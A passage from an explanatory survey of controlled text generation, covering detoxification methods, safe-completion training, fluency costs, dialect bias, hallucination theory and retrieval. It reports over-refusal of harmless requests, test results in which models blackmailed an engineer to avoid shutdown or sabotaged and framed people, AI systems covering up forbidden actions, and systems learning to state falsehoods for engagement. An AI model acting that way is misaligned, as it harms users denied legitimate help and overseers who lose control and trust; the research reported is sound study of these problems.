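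Training on only one of the two sets failed. Mistral repeated more of its prompts when trained only on the polite paraphrases, and 65% of its output was toxic. Training only on the toxic paraphrases reduced toxicity to zero, but the model produced only strings of single characters. The full method did little harm to Mistral's other abilities. Its score on a trivia test fell from 0.71 to 0.68, and most other scores changed by a point or two.

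### From refusal to safe completion

A model can score well on toxicity without being useful. Liang and colleagues compare two responses to the remark "His child is really stupid." "I can't answer" is harmless but unhelpful, while a better response objects to the remark and offers to look for the problem behind it.

Another weakness of training a model only on when to refuse is that the model's decision depends on how a request is worded. In one example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technically worded question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

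Their alternative judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ is a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by pointing to a safe way of reaching the user's goal. Here are some invented values for a risky request:

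| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Some risky detail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is. If they were added, the full instructions would score 1.0, nearly as much as the 1.1 for a flat refusal.

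OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to focus on whether a response would make harm materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. The user's intent still matters, so the model should refuse even general information to someone who announces a plan to hurt people.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one of them using the new method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first OpenAI model trained with that method. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new training made the model in the controlled comparison safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10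 on malicious ones, though it was also newer and more capable.

People who judged responses to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed:

| Comparison | Safe responses | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training vs. safe completion | 87% vs. 90% | 30% vs. 53% |
| o3 vs. GPT-5 | 85% vs. 90% | 32% vs. 56% |

GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious. Among unsafe responses to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

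Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain is due to the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and any safety advice a higher one. The test covered four categories of harm, including hate speech but not misinformation.

### Finding and subtracting a direction for toxicity

PPLM, the early form of activation steering, worked out a new change to the activations for every token. Newer methods find one direction in advance and reuse it:

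1. Researchers collect pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one not.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at a chosen place in the network.
3. They subtract the average activations for the non-toxic sentences from those for the toxic ones. Whatever the two sets share cancels out, and the difference is the toxicity direction $v$.
4. While the model writes, a program subtracts a multiple of $v$ from its activations, so that $z$ becomes $z - \alpha v$.

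Suppose the activations have only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for toxic sentences and (1, 1) for non-toxic ones. The direction is the difference, (2, 0). With a strength of 0.5, steering changes an activation of (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays the same. In a real model, the direction always includes some features unrelated to toxicity, so strong steering changes those too.

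### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to ideas a person can recognise.

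The group passed insults and obscenities through each model and noted which features responded to the most words. They checked the features' descriptions by hand and kept three to eight per layer. They then subtracted a feature's direction either at every token, throughout any text that triggered the feature, or only at the tokens that triggered it.

The tests used the smallest GPT-2 and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scored the toxicity, and a language model rated the fluency of 250 outputs.

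Constant steering at high strength reduced GPT-2's average toxicity almost to zero, but at strengths of 1.5 and above nearly all its output was incoherent. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, 2.5, and its fluency stayed about the same. At high strengths, constant steering reduced toxicity more than DPO and the other methods tested. Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma stayed more fluent than GPT-2 because it is larger or because its autoencoder has a different design.

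Even at full strength, steering hardly changed GPT-2's scores on standard benchmarks, apart from a drop of about 6% on one reading test. Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering left the model's knowledge intact and mainly disrupted its choice of replacement words. The benchmarks mostly require the model to choose between given answers, so stable scores are not evidence that the model can still write.

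A larger dictionary made steering less effective. With about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity was 0.062 higher on average, because the larger dictionary split toxicity into several narrower features. Subtracting those features together reduced the difference to 0.01.

After steering, an instruction-following version of Gemma could still discuss toxic language and explain why slurs cause harm, though it garbled or censored some of the words. As with DExperts, reversing the sign could make a model more toxic.

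### Choosing where to steer

The same research group at the University of Illinois later studied which parts of a model to steer. Each layer contains attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, picks the heads whose activations best predict whether a text is toxic. But a head's activations can predict toxicity even if the head doesn't cause it.

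Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, instead rank heads by their probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature $Z$ and an outcome $Y$, this is

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y = \text{toxic if } Z \text{ is present, and } Y = \text{non-toxic if } Z \text{ is absent}\big)$$

Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from recorded activations. They need a second model to account for influences that many heads share, such as the topic. They describe the result as a principled way to select heads and do not claim to have fully identified the causes of toxicity.

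They tested four open models on prompts derived from ToxiGen. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, earlier method | Toxicity, CausalDetox | Perplexity, before and after CausalDetox | Fluency, before and after CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 13.0, 13.0 | 1.50, 1.74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 12.2, 13.1 | 1.59, 1.37 |
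| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 9.4, 10.8 | 1.65, 1.49 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 9.5, 10.3 | 1.58, 1.38 |

CausalDetox reduced toxicity by 22% to 40%, beating the earlier method on every model. The paper reports that fluency was preserved, but on these prompts it fell for three of the four models. When two people rated 60 of Llama's texts in a blind test, average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with the earlier method and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between the two methods is about one text in 60.

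Stronger steering can damage the text abruptly. On a third set of prompts, steering 18 of Mistral's heads at a strength of 2 gave a toxicity of 0.289 and a perplexity of 9.5. At a strength of 5, toxicity fell to 0.046, but perplexity rose to 71.8 and fluency dropped from 1.79 to 0.30.

Wang and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each prompt from similar examples. This lowered Llama's toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts slightly further, from 0.183 to 0.173, but raised perplexity to 14.8 and added a search before each response. Fine-tuning the selected heads without steering reduced toxicity to 0.220.

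*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but shifts the wording toward an explanation and constructive alternatives, much as safe-completion training does.

### How far trained restraint carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of training depends on how well it generalizes to new ones. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that safety training is often superficial, and that clever prompts or a little more fine-tuning can get around it.

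Some of the most detailed evidence comes from tests of AI agents, which use software tools as well as write text. Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three of these dilemmas to compare kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. Without this training, the rate of misconduct was 22%.

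Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding ethical reasons for behaving well to the responses lowered it to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on imitations of the test did not improve the model's results on separate, broader audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it.

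A different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked as well as the 85-million-token one. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. The model trained on it also did better on the broader audit. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the group left out the step in which Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

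Training on documents can also change how a model generalizes from later training. In one experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand.

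These results show that restraint can carry over to situations unlike those in training, but they cover only a few kinds of misconduct in one company's models. The three dilemmas involved blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, not toxic or false text. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more sceptical in the later *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This assessment is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the effects of training on the most obvious data carried over badly. But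 Lindsey also considers behaviour outside the experiments, so his assessment is the safer guide to what a developer should expect from a new round of training.

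## What control costs in fluency and usefulness

Methods that make harmful text rarer usually change harmless text as well. The damage takes four main forms:

- Loss of fluency: the text becomes ungrammatical or unnatural.
- Loss of diversity: the model falls back on a few safe phrasings. The usual measure is the share of distinct words or word pairs in a set of outputs.
- Loss of accuracy: the model does worse on ordinary tasks such as answering questions.
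- Over-refusal: the model turns down harmless requests.

Losses in fluency, diversity and usefulness can occur separately. A model that answered every prompt with "Thank you for your question" would be fluent and harmless, but its answers would never vary and would help nobody.

### The smallest possible change

Some change is unavoidable, and a short derivation gives its minimum size. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes text $y$ after a given prompt, and let $P(a)$ be the share of its texts that have the attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic. The most faithful way to restrict the model is to drop every text without the attribute and rescale the rest:

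$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P(a)} \text{ if } y \text{ has attribute } a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The KL divergence from the original is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over the texts that remain. That ratio is $1/P(a)$ for every one of them, so

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{1}{P(a)} = -\ln P(a)$$

No other way of guaranteeing the attribute stays closer to the original. If $r$ is any distribution over texts that all have the attribute, then

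$$D_{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \ln P(a)$$

and the first term on the right is never negative. The earlier results for banning a word and for regenerating rejected replies are special cases of this formula.

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Spread over a text of 20 tokens, the minimum is small unless the attribute is rare:

| Share of texts with the attribute | Total divergence | Divergence per token |
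|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.23 |

A model that is usually polite should lose almost no fluency or usefulness if it is made to be polite all the time. It loses more after a prompt that strongly invites abuse, because few of the likely continuations are acceptable.

Papers on control seldom report this divergence. They usually report perplexity, which can rise or fall as the text moves away from the original, so comparing the minimum with published results is only suggestive.

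An averaging argument gives a rough ceiling on perplexity. Perplexity is always positive, so the texts that remain contribute at most the entire original average, and their own average is at most the original average divided by $P(a)$. If 5% of the continuations of every prompt were toxic, slightly more than the 4.2% that Surana and colleagues measured for the smallest GPT-2, exact restriction could raise an average perplexity of 25.6 to at most 26.9.

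### Twelve rows from five papers

Yidou-Weng and colleagues give the fullest comparison of detoxification methods on one model, the large version of GPT-2. Their table includes MuCoLa, a method from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) designed to revise a whole text repeatedly until it meets a set of constraints. DAPT is domain-adaptive training. The second column, added here, shows where each row's figures first appeared.

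| Method | Figures from | Prompts with toxic output | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weng and colleagues | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | Liu and colleagues | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | Liu and colleagues | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | Liu and colleagues | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | Liu and colleagues | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | Kumar and colleagues | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
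| MuCoLa | Kumar and colleagues | 8.8% | 29.9 | 0.82 |
| PPO | Lu and colleagues | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | Lu and colleagues | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| DPO | Weng and colleagues | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | Weng and colleagues | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 1.5% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

PPLM and DAPT seem to make the model more toxic only because their scores were measured earlier than the untreated model's, the same mismatch as in the TRACE paper. Compared with the 52.0% that Liu and colleagues measured for the untreated model in 2021, PPLM had almost no effect and DAPT lowered that figure by about a third.

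The untreated model's perplexity was nearly the same in both tests, at 25.5 and 25.6, which supports the view that Perspective had changed rather than the text. A single correction factor would not fix the older rows. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored several methods' outputs, most methods kept their relative positions, but DAPT looked better than before and UDDIA looked worse.

The perplexity column has a similar fault. Quark's 12.5 should be compared with the 11.3 that Lu and colleagues report for untreated GPT-2, not with the table's untreated figure, which is about twice as high. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reports another run of Quark with a perplexity of 17.2 and toxic output for 11.8% of prompts, more than three times the rate Lu and colleagues found.

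The published tables also appear to contain a copying error. Kumar and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.437 for FUDGE, but the two later papers list it as 0.302, which is Kumar and colleagues' value for DExperts.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. GeDi raised perplexity from 25.5 to 60.0 and DExperts raised it to 32.4, both far above the rough ceiling of 26.9. A milder setting of TRACE came close to the ceiling, with a perplexity of 27.5 and toxic output for 2.6% of prompts. A stronger setting lowered the toxic share by one percentage point but raised perplexity by 2.3.

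### Low perplexity and narrow text

DPO had the same toxic share as the milder setting of TRACE, and its perplexity of 21.6 was below that of the untreated model. However, its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.87 to 0.76, the lowest in the table, so the lower perplexity does not mean that DPO improved the writing.

Weng and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the continuations, which was 52.1 for untreated GPT-2, 52.5 with TRACE and 39.5 after DPO. Entropy is logarithmic, so DPO left the model with effectively thousands of times fewer continuations to choose from. TRACE reduced toxicity by a similar amount without this loss of variety.

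Repetition also lowers perplexity, and Kumar and colleagues saw it in their own method, which often ended texts of 50 tokens with repeated phrases. In a test of steering towards positive sentiment, they also measured how often a classifier accepted the output as grammatical:

| Method | Positive outputs | Perplexity | Accepted as grammatical | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 38.6 | 78.7% | 0.64 |
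| FUDGE | 67.6% | 10.3 | 94.0% | 0.51 |
| DExperts | 91.2% | 55.4 | 81.6% | 0.61 |
| GeDi | 99.0% | 268.7 | 54.0% | 0.69 |

FUDGE produced tidy but monotonous text. It had by far the lowest perplexity, but repetition can lower perplexity. GeDi's output was the most positive and used the most varied words, but barely half of it passed as grammatical, and garbled text can also score high on diversity.

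Some readers prefer the more predictable text. In paired comparisons by Lu and colleagues, people found Quark's output more fluent than GPT-2's in 26% of cases and less fluent in 19%. But a reader who sees only one text from a model can't tell that the model would write nearly the same thing again.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Yidou-Weng and colleagues made a model write sentences containing certain keywords. With an ordinary hidden Markov model as the guide, the average perplexity was 36, but the worst sentence reached 1,570. LTLA lowered the average only slightly, to 34, but cut the worst case to 672.

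Kumar and colleagues therefore rank methods by how close their perplexity is to that of the untreated model, in either direction. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, replace perplexity with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p_M(S)$ is the scoring model's probability for sentence $S$, $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' overall frequencies, and $|S|$ is its length. Suppose two four-token sentences both have a log probability of −12 under the model, and so a perplexity of about 20. If the first has common words, with $\ln p_u = -20$, and the second has rare words, with $\ln p_u = -36$, their SLORs are 2 and 6. SLOR does not reward common words, but a repeated rare phrase could still score well, so SLOR needs to be used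 with a measure of diversity.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

Accuracy losses have mostly been smaller, as in the tests of contrastive perplexity and activation steering. *UniDetox* (2025) reports a method that extracts detoxifying text from one model and trains others on it. It reduced toxicity in GPT-2 XL more than competing methods did, while perplexity and accuracy stayed close to the untreated model's. The same text also detoxified three other models, each with about 7 billion parameters, without further tuning.

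In one of the paper's controls, training GPT-2 XL on ordinary samples of its own output also made it less toxic, ranking fourth among the methods tested. Some of the benefit of detoxifying text may therefore come from the extra training rather than the text's content.

### Text by and about minorities

Two papers from 2021 found that the control methods of that time could have acceptable average results while one group of users experienced most of the loss in fluency or usefulness.

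In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 in several ways and measured its perplexity on tweets written by people. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting that kind of language. PPLM, one of these methods, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

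The gap also grew as control got stronger. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English without detoxification, and nearly 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering.

The group also asked people to compare continuations of 100 tweets. All the methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations stayed on topic less well when the tweet was in African American English. When judging which continuation was more on topic, readers chose GeDi's detoxified text half as often for tweets in African American English as for tweets in White-aligned English.

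This damage was avoidable in principle, because exact restriction divides the probability of every acceptable text by $P(a)$, making each one slightly more likely. Perplexity on harmless tweets should therefore fall a little, whatever their dialect.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the methods having been trained on online comments but tested on tweets. They blame the disproportionate harm on the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity.

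In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) took a model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried filtering its training data, filtering its output, and doing both. The strictest combination kept 22% of the training documents and reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic output from 44% to 1%. But detoxification also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

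Human judges often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification. A developer who kept lowering those scores would increasingly remove harmless text.

These experiments used small models that only continued text, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The same mechanism could still affect any model that developers train on biased labels.

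### Over-refusal

Assistants can make a similar error by refusing to respond. Xu and colleagues cite an early case, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

The figures for Anthropic's deployed filters range from 0.05% of queries flagged by its weapons classifiers to nearly 5% of sessions affected by the first safeguards on Claude Fable 5. These are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries, but the size of the gap still suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on how much a developer decides to block. Even when the overall rate is low, it can be high for particular users. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, biologists would have met the block constantly, though the average customer would hardly have noticed it.

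Part of the problem is that a request may not show why someone is making it, and a better classifier can't supply that information. Suppose 1,000 people ask, in identical words, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and 999 want to avoid an accident while one wants to make the gas. A classifier that reads only the request must block all of them or none.

A partial answer reduces the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the model can name the products to keep apart without explaining how to produce more gas. OpenAI's safe-completion training takes this approach. It made responses more helpful without making them less safe overall, so at least some of the earlier refusals had reduced usefulness without improving safety.

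### Two attributes at once

Developers usually want several attributes together, such as text that is both polite and on topic. The minimum cost then has two parts:

$$-\ln P(a, b) = -\ln P(a) - \ln P(b \mid a)$$

If the attributes are independent, their penalties add up. If they conflict, few texts with the first attribute also have the second, so the second term is large.

Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards text that was both political and non-toxic on 7,500 prompts. A classifier scored political content from 0 to 1.

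| Steering | Prompts with toxic output | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.17 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 2.6% | 0.17 | 27.3 |
| Political | 24.4% | 0.33 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.34 | 29.7 |
| Both, with stronger political steering | 2.4% | 0.52 | 32.8 |

Detoxification worked as well with political steering as without it, and adding detoxification to political steering raised perplexity by only 0.4. The group found no significant conflict between the two attributes in this data, although one might expect political text to be ruder.

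Kumar and colleagues tested conflicting attributes. They asked for a continuation with positive sentiment that contained a word typical of negative text, or the reverse, and their method failed almost 90% of the time. Such texts are rare, so any method has to shift the model far from its usual output to produce them.

Papers that control two attributes usually average the separate success rates, which can hide such failures. If 90% of texts have the right sentiment and, independently, 80% have the right topic, the average is 85% but only 72% have both. Lorandi and Belz count a text as a success only if it meets both requirements.

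### Unavoidable loss or poor approximation

Xu and colleagues see a tension between controlling a model and keeping it reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. Weng and colleagues likewise expect any method that detoxifies a model without narrowing its output to raise perplexity slightly. The opposing view is that most of the observed damage comes from inaccurate guides, biased labels and overly strong control.

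The evidence suggests that reducing toxicity on ordinary prompts need not make text much less fluent. The theoretical minimum loss is close to zero, and the better methods have come near it. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested LTLA on continuations of 1,000 tokens, where small errors have many chances to accumulate. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.37 to 0.16, while perplexity went from 13.7 to 13.6 and the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.77. Control does reduce fluency or usefulness when the desired attributes conflict, when the prompt makes acceptable text rare, or when the model cannot distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

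Better evidence would come from running every method under the same conditions, which Lorandi and Belz have done for 12 systems. Of 44 suitable papers, only 10 had released working code and trained models. The pair ran each system with its original settings on shared sets of prompts and averaged the verdicts of three classifiers. Toxicity was not among the attributes they tested. The table shows how often selected systems achieved the requested sentiment, out of two, or topic, out of four:

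| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction and two examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% (science only) |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |

Most systems did worse than their original papers had reported. The most surprising result was for DExperts, which did no better than chance. In the original test by Liu and colleagues, it produced the requested sentiment about 95% of the time after neutral prompts. A result so close to chance may mean that the steering never took effect in the new run, so it is weak evidence against the method.

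The differences between systems show that success depends heavily on the method and its implementation, but a high success rate doesn't measure how much fluency or usefulness is lost. GeDi came close to the top for both attributes, yet Kumar and colleagues found its positive text ungrammatical almost half the time.

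## Steering a model towards truth

Every method of controlled generation needs a way to score the attribute it should produce. Truth is harder to score than politeness because the wording of a text is not enough to determine whether it is true, which is also a problem for filtering.

The sentence "The deadline to register to vote is 5 October" can be true in one American state or election and false in another. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change with every election. A program that steered a model towards "5 October" would need the user's location and the current year. The model's weights can't supply a date that officials set after training ended.

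Politeness is also easier to learn than factual accuracy, because polite and rude sentences follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, and a model can apply those patterns to new sentences. Facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore expect pretrained models to make few errors in politeness, spelling or grammar, but many about facts that their training text rarely mentions.

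### Errors and falsehoods on request

A model can write something false by mistake, when the user wants a true answer, or on request, as in a villain's speech or a fake news story. Better knowledge reduces mistakes, but it doesn't stop a model from writing falsehoods on request and may make them more convincing. Limiting requested falsehoods requires other measures, such as refusals or a truth constraint, which tells or trains a model to argue only with accurate claims.

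Evans and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise sales or clicks could learn to make false statements that increase them, even if neither the user nor the developer wanted it to. They call such statements lies, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asked for a named researcher's birthday only if the model knew it. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. The paper argues that pretraining makes some guessing unavoidable and that benchmarks then reward it.

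Their argument starts from a generous assumption, that every statement in the training text is true. They then show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort this set if a program accepts the statements to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. The model's rate of false output then has a lower limit:

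$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the test set the program sorts wrongly, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the program rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test set. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, as expected from a blind guess among 365 dates.

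The next premise is that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because ordinary text rarely consists of that phrase.

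The paper also estimates how often a pretrained model should hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern. It uses Alan Turing's result that the share of observations seen exactly once roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind should belong to people the model has never encountered. The model can only guess at these, and pretraining teaches it to state a birthday about as often as the text does. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

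This explanation does not cover every error. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The assumption of true training text also leaves out imitative falsehoods, such as the myth about cracking your knuckles. In an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. *Innovation* (2026) observes that this definition contains no notion of truth apart from the source of the text.

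Hallucinations are avoidable in principle. A program with a list of known answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never produce one. The last premise explains why later training has not brought models closer to that behaviour. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who uses these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. The premise is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the paper documents the scoring rules and does not measure how much they influence developers.

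### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With no penalty the threshold is 0, and with a penalty of 3 it is 3/4.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
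|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Without a penalty, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats "I don't know", so the model should always guess. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. (The 2025 paper pairs this threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

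The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, which counts only right answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz but decline to answer when a mistake would be serious. They acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.

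### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model facts that its weights do not contain. A program turns the user's question into a search, copies passages from the results into the prompt, and has the model answer from them, usually with citations. The model can then give the new voting deadline if officials changed it last week. Retrieval fails if the passages are false or the answer departs from them.

Models depart from their sources fairly often. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. About one in nine factual claims in the summaries had no support in the cited pages. Only a small fraction of these were invented, and the rest lacked citations, so the figure measures sourcing more than falsehood.

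False passages can do more damage. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests ten chatbots on false claims in the news. According to The Decoder, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but none a year later, after gaining access to web search. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The remaining share, which debunked the claim, therefore rose from 51% to 65%.

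Models reject false narratives more often when someone has already published a correction. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, which could account for some of the gap.

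### Training on factuality preferences

Preference training can reward accuracy as well as politeness. A developer can have the model write two answers to a question, then split each answer into claims and check them against a reference work. The answer with the larger share of true claims is preferred, and DPO or reinforcement learning makes answers like it more likely. The score also has to reward completeness, because otherwise an answer with a single true claim would score perfectly.

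This kind of training can't teach a model every fact, but it may teach the model to leave out doubtful claims. Kalai and colleagues review earlier work which found that a model's activations carry information about whether its statements are correct, and training can use this information.

The same review reports that preference training with human or AI feedback has reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The training text usually contains plenty of correct information on these subjects, so preference training only has to make the model more likely to produce it than the myth. Adding new facts is riskier. In a 2024 experiment that the review cites, fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar information at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

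### Abstention

A developer can train a model to abstain by using the score with a penalty as the reward in reinforcement learning. The expected reward is then highest when the model answers only if it is likely to be right and otherwise says "I don't know". o4-mini and GPT-5-mini abstain at different rates, which suggests that training can change how often a model abstains, though the two models also differ in other ways.

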